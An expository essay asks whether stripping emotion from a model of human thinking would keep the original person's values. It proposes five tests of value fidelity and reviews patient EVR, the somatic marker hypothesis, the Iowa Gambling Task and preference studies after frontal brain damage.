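# Does removing emotion from a model of human thinking preserve its judgment and values?

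## What removing emotion could mean, and how to tell whether values survive

Some proposed AI systems would copy human thinking. One way to do this is to train a model to predict what people write or choose. Another is brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's own internal processes, though nobody has managed this for a human brain. With either method, builders could copy emotion along with everything else, leave it out, or turn it down. Leaving it out or turning it down is appealing because a copy that cannot panic or suffer looks safer to run and kinder to make, but it is unclear whether the copy would still judge and value things as the original person did. Most of the evidence comes from neurology and moral psychology, where researchers have tested people who lost some of their emotion to disease, injury or medication.

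Suppose a company builds a copy of a retired nurse. It has her memories, vocabulary and knowledge of hospitals, but no fear, guilt, pleasure or sympathy. Her daughter asks the copy whether to move her father into a care home. It will presumably answer, and may well sound like the nurse. The daughter still has to work out whether her mother would have given this advice, whether the copy would give it again next week, and whether the copy would act on it if it could make phone calls.

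### What counts as emotion

Affect is the family of states that feel or function as good or bad for someone, including emotions, moods, pleasure and pain. Valence is how positive or negative such a state is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, valence is the only defining feature of affect on which researchers broadly agree. An emotion, such as fear of a dog, is usually brief and about something. A mood lasts longer and often has no clear object. A feeling is the conscious part of an emotion or mood. Researchers dispute whether hunger and pain are emotions, but both are affect.

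The words "or function" matter in that definition because some researchers reserve the word "emotion" for conscious experience, while others apply it to any state that serves the same function, whether in an animal, an infant or, recently, a language model. The second group leaves open whether the state is felt.

### Four things to remove, at two times

An engineer told to "remove the emotion" would need to know which part of it to remove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She appraises the bear as dangerous, her heart races, she has an unpleasant feeling, her jaw drops and she tends to flee. Removing her fear could mean removing her felt experience, her bodily reactions, her outward expression, or the internal signal of value, which is whatever registers the bear as bad and makes that count against staying put.

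Emotional expression can occur without feeling. Some neurological disorders make people laugh or cry without any happiness or sadness, and a chatbot that stops writing "I'm so sorry to hear that" may have lost nothing else. Pleasure and the value signal can also separate, at least partly. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, helps to represent value and produce emotional responses. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews studies of people with damage there. In a gambling task, these patients still rated their wins as pleasant and had normal bodily responses to them. They did much worse when the worth of something changed and they had to revise their estimate of it.

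When emotion is removed matters as much as what is removed. An adult who loses affect has already spent decades learning what to care about with affect intact, while an infant who loses it has not. Neurologists therefore distinguish adult-onset from early-onset damage, and Messimeris and colleagues note that early damage tends to leave more pronounced deficits. A model trained on human text doesn't fit neatly into either group, since it may never have had affect of its own, yet it learns from people who learned what matters through affect.

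### Five tests

Value fidelity is how closely the altered mind's judgments, preferences and actions match the original's. Five tests measure it, and the nurse's copy can illustrate each.

- Knowledge: it states the same norms. Asked whether a nurse may lie to a patient about a prognosis, it gives her rule.
- Verdicts: it judges cases the same way. Told of a dying man who has asked not to hear his results, it reaches the decision she would have reached.
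- Stability: it gives the same answer again. The same case comes back a week later with the names changed, and the decision does not move.
- Action: it acts on the judgment. Having concluded that somebody ought to ring the man's brother, it rings him.
- Endorsement: the nurse, or people who knew her well, read its decisions and accept them as hers.

Passing the knowledge test shows little by itself, because a well-indexed textbook of nursing ethics would pass too. The stability test needs a baseline, because the nurse would sometimes have contradicted herself, and the copy should not have to be more consistent than her. Endorsement is the hardest of the five tests to interpret. She might dislike a faithful copy, as people dislike recordings of their own voice, and her family might accept an unfaithful one that used her turns of phrase.

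### A simple model of choice

Why would losing affect make a mind fail one of these tests and pass another? It depends on what affect was doing, and a small model that psychologists use for choice helps to separate the possibilities. Each option has features, each feature has a weight, and the option's value is the weighted sum:

value = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

*Effort and substance use* (2026), a study of tobacco use, includes a simple model in which the value of a task is R − kE. R is the pay in dollars, E is the effort (0.3 for an easy task, 1.0 for a hard one) and k is how heavily the person weighs effort. If the easy task pays $1 and the hard one $3, someone with k = 1 values them at 0.7 and 2.0 and should take the hard task. Someone with k = 4 values them at −0.2 and −1.0 and should take the easy one, so changing k alone reverses the choice.

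Real people do not always pick the option they value more, so the model turns values into probabilities with what is known as a softmax rule. For two options worth A and B,

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − B) / T))

where T is the amount of noise. The person with k = 1 takes the hard task 79% of the time if T is 1, and only 56% of the time if T is 5, though nothing about their values has changed. Two more pieces complete the picture. A person needs some drive to act at all, however clear the ranking. And the weights have to come from somewhere: in the usual account, each outcome shifts them by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the gap between how good the outcome was and how good the person expected it to be.

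Affect could be at work in any of these places, and each gives a different failure.

| If affect… | …then without it the copy… | Test it fails first |
|---|---|---|
| supplies the weights | gives steady advice that leaves something out: it recommends the care home on cost and safety, and the father's dread of leaving counts for nothing | verdicts |
| reduces the noise | gives the nurse's advice on average but contradicts itself from one day to the next | stability |
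| provides the drive | gives the right advice and never telephones anyone | action |
| teaches the weights | keeps her old judgments but cannot revise them, if the loss came after learning; has no judgments of hers to keep, if it came before | verdicts, on new matters or on everything |

The last row is easy to underrate because a copy that lost its affect after learning could pass every test on the day of its release and go wrong only as the world changed. Patients with vmPFC damage show a similar problem on a small scale. In an experiment that Messimeris and colleagues describe, the patients kept choosing the cue for a food after they had eaten their fill of it.

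The rows are also harder to tell apart in data than in the table. Apathy, a clinical loss of self-started, goal-directed behaviour, looks like a failure of drive, and *Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy* (2015) supports that reading. Participants' apathy scores did not correlate significantly with how strongly reward or effort influenced their choices, but did correlate with how much effort they would spontaneously make for the smallest reward. Yet *Apathy in older adults is associated with selective overweighting of effort* (2026) links apathy to a change in the weight given to effort.

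Noise can also look like a change in values. Much of the moral research uses sacrificial dilemmas, stories that ask whether to harm one person in order to save several. If the nurse approves of the harm in two out of ten such stories, a copy that answered at random would approve in about five, and a researcher who counted approvals would conclude that the copy had become more willing to sacrifice people. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) argue in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that an even split of answers could come from two ways of reasoning, from one way that is prone to error, or from guessing. Asking each question twice would reveal guessing, because the two answers would disagree half the time, which is a good reason to use the stability test alongside the verdicts.

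### What the main theories predict

Rationalists hold that moral judgment comes from reasoning, including reasoning too quick to notice. May (2018) defends this view in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, citing experiments in which people's verdicts depend on whether a harm was intended and whether the agent caused it or merely let it happen. People often judge this way without being aware of the rule they are following. May thinks feelings can direct attention to such facts, and that they often follow from the judgment. He accepts that feelings may be necessary for normal moral development and for motivation, but denies that mature judgment requires them. If he is right, an adult who lost emotion should keep their knowledge and moral verdicts but might not act on them. Losing emotion in infancy could impair the verdicts as well.

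Part of May's evidence concerns disgust unrelated to the case being judged, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room. He cites a meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoff Goodwin of 51 experiments with over 5,000 participants. Such disgust made moral judgments harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation overall, and had no effect in the unpublished studies. This undermines the view that a stray feeling can make an act seem wrong. It is much weaker evidence about removing emotion, because the experiments added irrelevant disgust to a working mind rather than taking away its sympathy.

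Sentimentalists think feeling plays the leading role in moral judgment. For David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, moral approval is a special kind of pleasure that people get from contemplating someone's character. They feel it through sympathy, by sharing in what others feel, and they correct it for their own bias and interests. Hume thought that reasoning was often needed to get the facts straight first, but that it could not make the final judgment or move anyone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) uses this to answer May, arguing that people may well reason their way to "this will hurt him" and still need a feeling to conclude "this is wrong". On that account, the nurse's copy could recite her norms, much as an anthropologist can recite the norms of a village, but it should struggle with new cases and have no motive to act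 on the norms. Some sentimentalists also hold that a moral judgment partly consists of a feeling. On their view, the copy makes no moral judgments, and no test of its behaviour could show otherwise.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionism is a modern theory related to Hume's view. Haidt holds that most moral judgments are intuitions set off by quick flashes of affect, and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards, to justify them to other people. His best-known evidence is that people go on condemning a harmless case of sibling incest after they have run out of reasons. Critics reply that people may be responding to real risks that they cannot put into words on the spot. If Haidt is right, a mind without affect should lose most of its moral judgments but stay fluent in defending such judgments, which would be a bad combination in an adviser. This prediction depends largely on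 whether the quick intuitions are affective. May accepts that they are quick and automatic but denies that this makes them emotions. If he is right, they would survive the removal of emotion.

The dual-process theory of Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, makes the most specific prediction. *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2013) compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings (gut reactions) and a manual mode (explicit reasoning). In the standard illustration, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people approve of pulling a switch that diverts it towards one person, and most disapprove of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene argues that pushing the man provokes a strong emotional reaction, which overrides the reasoning that one death is better than five. The theory predicts that without this reaction, people would give more utilitarian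 verdicts in cases like the footbridge, approving of the harm, while their other judgments would stay the same.

The effect would depend, though, on which part of the emotional alarm was removed. *Intuitive and Counterintuitive Morality* (2014) challenges Greene partly on this ground. It reports that people given a drug that reduced the bodily arousal of emotion became more inclined to refuse the harm, whereas a simple "less emotion, more arithmetic" rule would suggest the opposite. Quinlan and Cohen object to the measurement itself, since approving of the push does not show that anyone did the arithmetic.

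### Why no patient is a clean case

The direct way to choose between these theories is to ask people who have lost emotion to judge moral dilemmas. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) set out what each theory predicts in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. If emotion helps to cause moral judgment, people without it should judge emotionally charged dilemmas abnormally and milder ones normally, but if emotion only follows judgment, they should judge both kinds normally.

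Their six patients, all with adult-onset vmPFC damage, are about the closest neurological cases to the emotionless adviser, but they still had many emotions. Five of the six received the worst possible ratings for empathy, embarrassment and guilt, and all six had weak skin responses to disturbing pictures. But their everyday mood was normal, and patients with this damage can become excessively angry when provoked or frustrated. They had lost the social emotions and some control over the others.

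The injuries also remove abilities that are not affect, or not obviously so. Messimeris and colleagues describe patients who weigh the features of an artwork unusually when they choose between pictures, and who may have particular trouble when an option's worth depends on how its features combine. This could be described as a loss of feeling or a loss of calculation, and we cannot tell which from behaviour alone. The injuries also differ between patients. Some had a burst blood vessel, some a tumour that grew slowly enough for the brain to adapt, and some a blow to the head. Most have damage on only one side, so the other side may compensate, and a typical study has about ten patients or fewer. Studying one person closely, such as the man known as EVR, avoids averaging over different injuries, but it is still unclear what his injury removed.

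Psychopathy, a personality pattern marked by weak empathy, guilt and fear from early in life, is a less pure emotional deficit than it might seem. May points out that people with psychopathy also tend to be impulsive, easily distracted, deluded about their own importance and poor at recognising fear and sadness in other people's faces. Any of these traits could impair moral judgment independently of missing guilt.

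So evidence from patients can mislead us about whether values depend on affect. A patient's values may change because of damage unrelated to affect, or survive because the injury spared the affect that supports them.

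## Patient EVR and the Iowa Gambling Task

Much of the modern argument that good decisions need emotion began with an accountant known in the medical literature as EVR. Colombetti (2008) retells his story in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, drawing on the first case report, which Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio published in 1985. EVR joined a home-building firm at 25, married the same year and became its chief accountant at 32. His relatives considered him a natural leader. At 35 he had surgery for a brain tumour.

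Damasio calls EVR "Elliot" in *Descartes' Error* (1994). EVR's tumour had grown to the size of a small orange and pressed both frontal lobes upward from below. Surgeons removed it along with the frontal tissue it had ruined. EVR lost vmPFC tissue on both sides, and on the right the damage reached the white matter in the core of the frontal lobe, so his damage was not limited to the vmPFC.

EVR went back to work after three months and soon started a business with a man the firm had fired, apparently over his questionable reputation. Relatives warned EVR against it, but he invested all his money and went bankrupt. Other employers hired him and then fired him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left with the children after seventeen years of marriage. A month after the divorce he married again, against his relatives' advice, and that marriage lasted two years.

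EVR overthought small decisions. He could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing seating plans, menus and management, and driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was, and still not choose. Getting ready for work took him about two hours. He refused to throw away dead houseplants, six broken fans and five broken television sets.

Damasio was slow to notice the emotional change because EVR was calm and quietly funny. Over many hours of interviews, EVR described his own ruin without sadness or frustration, and Damasio suffered more than EVR seemed to. After one session of looking at pictures of burning houses and gory accidents, EVR volunteered that subjects that used to move him strongly, whether pleasant or unpleasant, no longer did. He still lost his temper occasionally, but only for a moment. So he had lost much, but not all, of his capacity for emotion as an adult.

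### What EVR could still do

EVR's intelligence scores were in the superior range. His memory, attention, language and arithmetic were sound, and he did well even on tests that usually reveal frontal damage. In one of these, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the examiner changes the rule without telling them. Most patients with frontal damage keep sorting by the old rule, but EVR completed six categories in seventy sorts.

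He also reasoned normally about other people's problems. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, quote an example from the 1985 report. A shipwrecked man kills and eats his companion, has nightmares after his rescue and goes to a psychiatrist, who refuses to treat him. EVR thought the psychiatrist was wrong, because a psychiatrist's duty is to treat people's mental ills, not to judge whether they deserve it.

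Jeffrey Saver and Damasio followed this up in 1991 with five tasks:

- Options: someone has broken a spouse's flowerpot, and EVR lists ways to keep the spouse from getting angry.
- Consequences: a bank teller hands over too much money, and EVR describes what the customer might think and what happens next.
- Planning: EVR invents the steps by which a newcomer to a neighbourhood ends up with good friends.
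- Prediction: EVR picks the cartoon that shows the likeliest outcome of a social scene.
- Moral reasoning: EVR decides whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, and justifies the answer.

He did at least as well as healthy people on the first four. On the fifth, his reasoning fell between the conventional stage, where 89% of middle-class American men are by age 36, and the more abstract stage that the other 11% have reached. At the end of one session, after listing many workable options, he smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

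These results are limited because only the moral task required a choice, and none of the tasks involved other people reacting to each move, as they do in life. The tasks were also mostly verbal. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), 20 patients with damage in this region were worse than healthy people at reading emotion from nonverbal expression, which matters when choosing a business partner. EVR may also have been unusually able. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, describe a more recent group study in which such patients came up with fewer valid ways of handling situations like an angry friend at a party.

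### The somatic marker hypothesis

EVR knew what people ought to do but felt little and made bad decisions. Damasio suspected that the lack of feeling explained the bad decisions. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes how this could happen ("somatic" means bodily). The process works roughly as follows.

1. Something happens that provokes an emotional reaction. A business partner disappears with the money, say. The vmPFC records a link between that kind of situation and that kind of reaction, while other regions store the facts.
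2. A similar deal comes up years later. The person recalls the facts, and the vmPFC sets off the old reaction again through regions such as the amygdala.
3. The reaction may really occur in the body, as a tight stomach or damp palms. Or the brain may only represent the body as if it were reacting, which Damasio calls the "as if" loop.
4. The reaction marks the option as bad or good. The person may notice it as a gut feeling, or it may tilt the choice without their noticing.
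5. Some options drop out immediately, and ordinary reasoning deals with the few that remain.

Damasio argues that without markers, the options look more or less equal. The person must then either reason through all of them, which is slow and error-prone, or choose at random or on impulse. In the simple model of choice, markers would supply the weights. Their absence could explain both EVR's difficulty choosing a restaurant and his bad choice of business partner.

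In an early experiment, Damasio's group measured skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes the skin sweat slightly. Patients with vmPFC damage responded normally to loud noises but not to pictures of disaster and mutilation. Linquist and Bartol point out that the response was missing only when the patients looked at the pictures in silence. When they described the pictures aloud, their skin responded as much as anyone's. The patients could evidently still become aroused by an upsetting scene, but they needed a prompt that healthy people did not.

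### The game and the skin responses

No standard test detected EVR's problem, so Antoine Bechara, a researcher in Damasio's laboratory, designed a new one with colleagues. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and turns over one card at a time from any deck. Every card pays something, and some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the payoffs, or that the game stops after 100 cards.

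| Deck | Pays per card | Penalties in every 10 cards | Net result of 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, of $25 to $75 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one, of $250 | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck A or B bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250. Ten from C or D bring in $500 and cost $250. Someone who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the original loan, while someone who stayed with C and D would gain $2,500.

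*The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reviews the Iowa experiments in detail. In the first, 44 healthy people tried every deck and gradually moved to C and D, while six patients with vmPFC damage kept preferring A and B to the end. Healthy people improved when they played again later, but EVR never learned despite playing repeatedly.

The second experiment also measured skin conductance, in 12 healthy people and seven patients. Both groups responded after they won or lost money. The healthy group also began to respond in the few seconds before choosing a card, and more strongly before choosing from a bad deck. The patients did not respond before choosing. Bechara and Damasio interpreted the early response as a somatic marker that warned the player against a bad choice.

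In the third experiment, the researchers stopped the game every so often and asked players what they thought was happening. The ten healthy players seemed to start favouring the good decks, and showing skin conductance responses before bad choices, while they still had no idea which decks were which. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad and went on choosing them anyway. This is the most troubling of the three results for value fidelity, because it suggests that a mind can reach the right conclusion and still not use it.

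### What healthy players know

A later study contradicted the claim that healthy players choose well before they know why. Bechara's team had asked only broad questions, such as what the players knew and how they felt about the game. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, asked 20 students more specific questions. After the first 20 cards and every ten cards after that, each student rated every deck, estimated its average result, and named the deck they would choose if they could use only one for the rest of the game. Another 20 students answered the original questions.

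At every stage, most of the students who got the detailed questions could identify one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far. They reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Nearly all those who chose well could also justify the choice with figures. So healthy people could be playing this game by ordinary conscious learning, without needing a hidden bodily signal.

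Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), replied that this finding didn't bear on their hypothesis, which concerns whether an emotional signal is present, not whether the player is conscious of the signal or of the facts. They also argued that the patients who had worked out the decks should have played well if knowledge were enough, and should have had an anticipatory skin response if knowledge produced it. Maia and McClelland had tested neither patients nor skin responses, and they accepted that the gap between what the patients knew and what they did remained unexplained.

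This is a fair defence of the broad idea that emotion helps turn knowledge into choice. But it doesn't show that the skin response is a warning, because the bad decks also involve the largest sums. Colombetti describes an experiment in which Tomb and colleagues (2002) changed the amounts so that the good decks had the bigger wins and losses. Healthy people then responded more strongly before choosing from the good decks. This suggests that the response mostly reflects the amount of money at stake.

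Dunn and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis needs more empirical support to remain tenable. They find reasonable evidence that the brain regions Damasio named are involved in decisions, but they find evidence of cause lacking. Patients who lacked the skin response also played badly, but one injury could produce both problems without either causing the other.

### Unlearning a first impression

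A simpler explanation of the patients' losses is that they have trouble dropping a preference they have already formed. The bad decks look best at first. Deck B carries no penalty until the ninth card, so after eight cards it has paid $800, against at most $400 from C or D. Everyone forms a preference for the high-paying decks and must then drop it to do well. Psychologists call this reversal learning, and Schneider and Koenigs cite several studies in which patients with vmPFC damage were bad at it in much simpler tasks.

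Fellows and Farah (2005) tested the explanation by reordering the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked attractive at the start. Patients with vmPFC damage then played about as well as healthy people, and Fellows and Farah attributed the original failure to trouble with reversal learning. If they are right, the patients can learn what is good for them but have trouble revising what they have learned, like the copy in the last row of the earlier table of failures.

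Bechara and colleagues replied that dropping a rewarding habit takes some kind of "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself emotional, so the somatic marker hypothesis predicts a failure of reversal. They also noted that many of these patients, including EVR, do very well on the card-sorting test, which requires people to abandon a rule that has been working.

The second answer is stronger, though it has a limit. In card sorting, the examiner says "right" or "wrong" after every card, whereas deck B pays out nine times for every large loss. Bechara and colleagues report that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but return to it sooner and more often. They cite modelling by Julie Stout which suggests that the patients rely on the latest result and give too little weight to earlier ones. Someone who learns this way would do well at card sorting but badly with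 deck B. The first answer weakens the hypothesis, because if any signal that stops a habit counts as a somatic marker, it is hard to see what failure of learning could count against the hypothesis.

None of this casts doubt on the failure itself. Schneider and Koenigs report that later studies have confirmed it and found it stable over time. Damage to the upper and outer frontal lobes can also produce poor scores, probably by weakening working memory and planning. But in a study of 344 people with brain damage, poor scores were most closely associated with vmPFC damage.

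### Thirty-eight hypotheses under one name

Some of the disagreement persists because "the somatic marker hypothesis" can mean many things. Colombetti separates two versions, and Damasio's writings move between them. In the general version, markers are a person's preferences in bodily form, and people need them to choose at all. Someone without them would dither, as EVR did outside the restaurants. In the specific version, markers bring distant consequences to mind, so someone without them would be rash, as EVR was with his savings.

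Colombetti argues that the gambling task supports neither version. The task cannot show that patients are shortsighted, because even a player who cared only about the next card, and judged each deck by its record so far, would abandon A and B once the losses mounted. The patients also clearly have preferences, since they keep choosing the same bad decks. Patients with damage to both amygdalae lack even the skin responses to winning and losing, and they too consistently choose badly.

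A different kind of task, which offers a choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, provides better evidence of shortsightedness. Schneider and Koenigs describe a study in which patients with vmPFC damage discounted delayed rewards more steeply than other people did. This supports Damasio's description of the patients, but it doesn't establish whether missing bodily signals cause their shortsightedness.

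Linquist and Bartol go further and count 38 versions. They divide a decision into seven stages: noticing that a decision is needed, generating options, finding the relevant considerations, knowing when to stop deliberating, valuing each option, ranking the options, and carrying out the choice. In each of the first six, markers might improve speed, accuracy or both, which makes 18 possibilities. In the last, they might supply motivation, which makes 19. In every case markers could be necessary or merely helpful, which doubles the total to 38.

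They think EVR's trouble lay at the two ends of this sequence. He did well on Saver and Damasio's tasks, which tested the middle. He seemed to lack the alertness to notice that a decision was due, or the drive to carry one out. The 1985 report describes a man who woke with no inner programme to get him washed, fed and off to work. In the simple model of choice, he would still have the weights but lack the drive.

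This reading fits the laboratory results better than Damasio's does, but it rests heavily on one man and partly on conflicting anecdotes. According to the 1985 report, EVR answered moral problems without hesitation, but according to the 1991 paper, he was reluctant to choose until someone prompted him. Nobody published timings. Missing drive also explains the restaurants and the slow mornings much better than it explains the second marriage, which he entered within a month against everyone's advice. Linquist and Bartol suggest that a faulty mechanism for noticing decisions could produce both the delays and the hasty marriage, if it sometimes failed to respond and sometimes responded too readily. That is possible, but an explanation this flexible would fit almost any pattern of bad choices.

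### Deciding with little feedback from the body

If somatic markers depend on feedback from the body, people who get little of that feedback should decide badly. Researchers can test this in two groups of patients. In pure autonomic failure, the nerves that control sweating, heart rate and blood pressure stop working properly, so emotions produce much smaller bodily changes than usual. A high spinal injury cuts off many of the signals the brain normally receives from the body.

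Colombetti reports that the patients with autonomic failure, whom Heims and colleagues tested in 2004, did better at the gambling task than healthy people. Those with spinal injuries, whom North and O'Carroll tested in 2001, did about as well as healthy people. So a person can learn to avoid the bad decks without a racing heart or sweating hands as a guide.

Both research teams were cautious about concluding more than that, because other channels of feedback remained open and the brain could have used the "as if" loop. Colombetti objects that Damasio's definition of a marker includes the gut, the muscles, the hormones and the brain's own simulation of all of them, so no experiment will rule out every channel. Still, the results make removing the bodily side of emotion in an adult look less dangerous than other kinds of affect removal, since it seems to do little harm to this sort of choice.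 The harm comes from damage to the brain, where the person's record of good and bad outcomes has to be applied to the next decision.

### When feeling less pays more

Losing emotion can also improve a person's results. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that patients with vmPFC damage make better decisions than healthy people on certain tasks. Shiv and colleagues (2005) had patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion play an investment game. In each round, players could keep their money or stake some of it on a gamble that made money on average. The patients earned more than the controls.

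Suppose a coin toss wins $3 or loses $2. The bet gains 50 cents on average, which is half of $3 minus half of $2. A player who minds losses twice as much as they enjoy gains will count the loss as $4, value the bet at minus 50 cents and turn it down. Without the extra dislike of losing, the same player would accept every time and gain money on average.

The same trait could help explain the losses in the Iowa Gambling Task. Schneider and Koenigs cite several studies in which patients with vmPFC damage took more risks than other people, including people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Risky choices made money in the investment game but lost it in the gambling task, so earnings are a poor guide to whether someone's values have survived. If a cautious woman would never have taken the investment bet and her copy takes it every time, the copy makes more money than she did but is less like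 her. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether she saw her caution as a weakness or as good sense.

### EVR on the five tests

EVR clearly passed the knowledge test. He knew the norms, could apply them to unfamiliar stories, and could explain his answers.

EVR's verdicts in the laboratory pass, although Saver and Damasio compared him with other people, and testing value fidelity would require a comparison with the answers he himself would have given at 34. His verdicts about his own life are much more doubtful. Either he judged the disreputable partner to be a sound investment, in which case his judgment had changed, or he judged the man a bad investment and invested anyway. The case reports don't show which. His answers to the moral problems of the 1980s are also weak evidence of how he would judge sacrificial dilemmas, on which other patients with vmPFC damage give unusual verdicts.

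EVR fails the action test. He needed prompting to start the day, and at work he might spend an entire afternoon deliberating over how to sort a client's papers. The patients who identified the bad decks but kept choosing from them show the failure even more clearly, because they stated the right judgment just before making the wrong choice. Greene and Haidt (2002) remark that people like EVR are more likely to hurt themselves than others. But if a copy advised thousands of people or managed their money, its failures could harm them.

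He also fails on endorsement, as far as anyone can judge. His family and friends could not understand how such a knowledgeable man, properly warned, could act so foolishly, and Damasio wrote that in many ways EVR was no longer himself. The careful accountant he had been at 34 would probably not have approved of what followed. EVR's calm about these events can't count as approval, because his lack of distress was an effect of the injury.

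His case provides the least evidence on the test of stability. He gave sensible answers to moral problems in 1985 and again in 1991, but they may not have been the same answers. In the Iowa Gambling Task, he consistently chose badly. The hours he spent outside restaurants suggest that his preferences may have wavered from one moment to the next, and other patients with vmPFC damage contradict themselves even when choosing between foods or colours.

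## Preferences and helping after frontal damage

EVR's hours outside restaurants may mean that he no longer had settled preferences. The Iowa Gambling Task is a poor test of this, because players also have to learn the payoffs, cope with risk and drop a first impression, and they could fail at any of these while knowing what they like. A simpler test is to show people two things at a time and ask which they prefer. They have nothing to learn and no answer is wrong, but their answers may be inconsistent across pairs. That would be a serious problem for value fidelity, because a mind with no ranking of its own has nothing to compare with the original's values.

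### Choosing between fruits, colours and puppies

Fellows and Farah (2007), in *The Role of Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Decision Making*, tested the preferences of 21 people with frontal damage and 19 healthy people. According to Fellows (2010), in *Damaged Self, Damaged Control*, participants chose between all possible pairs of foods, then of colours, then of famous people. The researchers ranked the items by how often each person had picked them, and counted the choices that went against that person's own ranking. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) made more of these inconsistent choices than healthy people did, but people whose frontal damage spared the vmPFC did not.

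The count is based on transitivity. Suppose a woman prefers apples to pears and pears to plums. Her preferences are transitive if she also prefers apples to plums. If she chooses plums over apples instead, her three choices form a cycle, and no ranking of the fruits fits them. A trader could exploit her by charging a few pence for each swap, from plums to pears, from pears to apples and from apples back to plums, until she ran out of money.

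*Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) used a related test from economics, which treats purchases as evidence of a ranking. If a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, she shows that she likes apples at least as much as pears. If she also buys pears when she could have afforded plums, she should never buy plums when apples would have cost her less. A shopper who avoids all such contradictions is choosing as if she had one fixed ranking and always bought the best thing she could afford. People with vmPFC damage were more likely to contradict themselves, even though they were choosing real food.

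Patients who choose inconsistently could be careless or confused by the format. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, checked this by adding questions with right answers. Fifteen people with vmPFC damage chose between pairs of fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies. They also judged which of two men looked older, which of two lines was longer and which of two patches was closer to pure blue. Their preferences were more erratic than those of healthy people, but their perceptual judgments were not significantly worse. They also took about as long to choose as healthy people did, so most of them were not dithering as EVR did.

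### Changing one's mind or having no ranking

A cycle can arise in two ways. The woman may reliably take plums over apples because she follows a rule or habit that doesn't amount to a ranking, or she may have a ranking and have wavered once. A single round of choices looks the same either way, but the difference matters a great deal when copying a person. Someone patient could still recover her values if she only wavered, whereas a reliable cycle means there is no ranking to recover.

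Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, separated the two by repeating the same choices many times. They tested 13 people with vmPFC damage, 10 with other frontal damage and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. They faced every pairing of five items in each category 15 times, usually over two days about a week apart. The researchers picked artworks and chocolates that people tend to like about equally, and gambles with the same average payoff, so the choices were close.

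Their test allows people to change their minds. It assumes that every answer follows some ranking, though possibly a different one each time. For any three items A, B and C, the probabilities of choosing one over another must then satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Suppose someone picks apples over pears 80% of the time, and pears over plums 80% of the time. If a mixture of rankings explains their choices, they must pick apples over plums at least 60% of the time. A rate of 40% would rule out any such mixture, because 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 is 1.2, and this total can't exceed 1.

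None of the patients with vmPFC damage significantly violated this condition in any of their 39 tests. The people with other frontal damage failed one of 30 tests, and the healthy people failed five of 60, mostly on the gambles. So the preferences of the patients with vmPFC damage were no less transitive than those of the other two groups.

Passing the test doesn't prove that somebody has preferences, because a person who tossed a coin for every choice would also pass (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well under 1). Yu and colleagues also give percentages for the four patients who produced the most cycles, and these are more reassuring, though they vary. Two of the patients chose their top-ranked artwork over their bottom-ranked one every time. Another did so only 60% of the time, which is hard to tell from guessing, but chose the top gamble over the bottom one 93% of the time. So these patients mostly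 had preferences, though some were weak.

Yu and colleagues also measured the wavering with a model in which evidence for one item or the other builds up until the person decides. The random part of the build-up was 0.12 on the model's scale in the vmPFC group, compared with 0.09 in healthy people and 0.07 in people with other frontal damage. Nothing else in the model differed between the groups. The difference from healthy people only just reached statistical significance, but the response times support it. When vmPFC patients chose the item they usually liked less, they took 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for healthy people, and extra randomness should produce fast mistakes of this kind.

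In a separate set of choices, where each pair appeared only once, about 10% of the vmPFC group's choices were cyclical, against 6% for healthy people. Unexpectedly, people with other frontal damage reached 9%, although they had performed normally in the two earlier studies that included such a group. Yu and colleagues suggest that the gambles may be responsible, since other frontal regions help with decisions about risk. Greater inconsistency about gambles would support that explanation, but there was no sign that the group differences depended on the category of choice. However, these people were no noisier than healthy people in the repeated choices, and none of them individually made significantly more cyclical choices than healthy people did.

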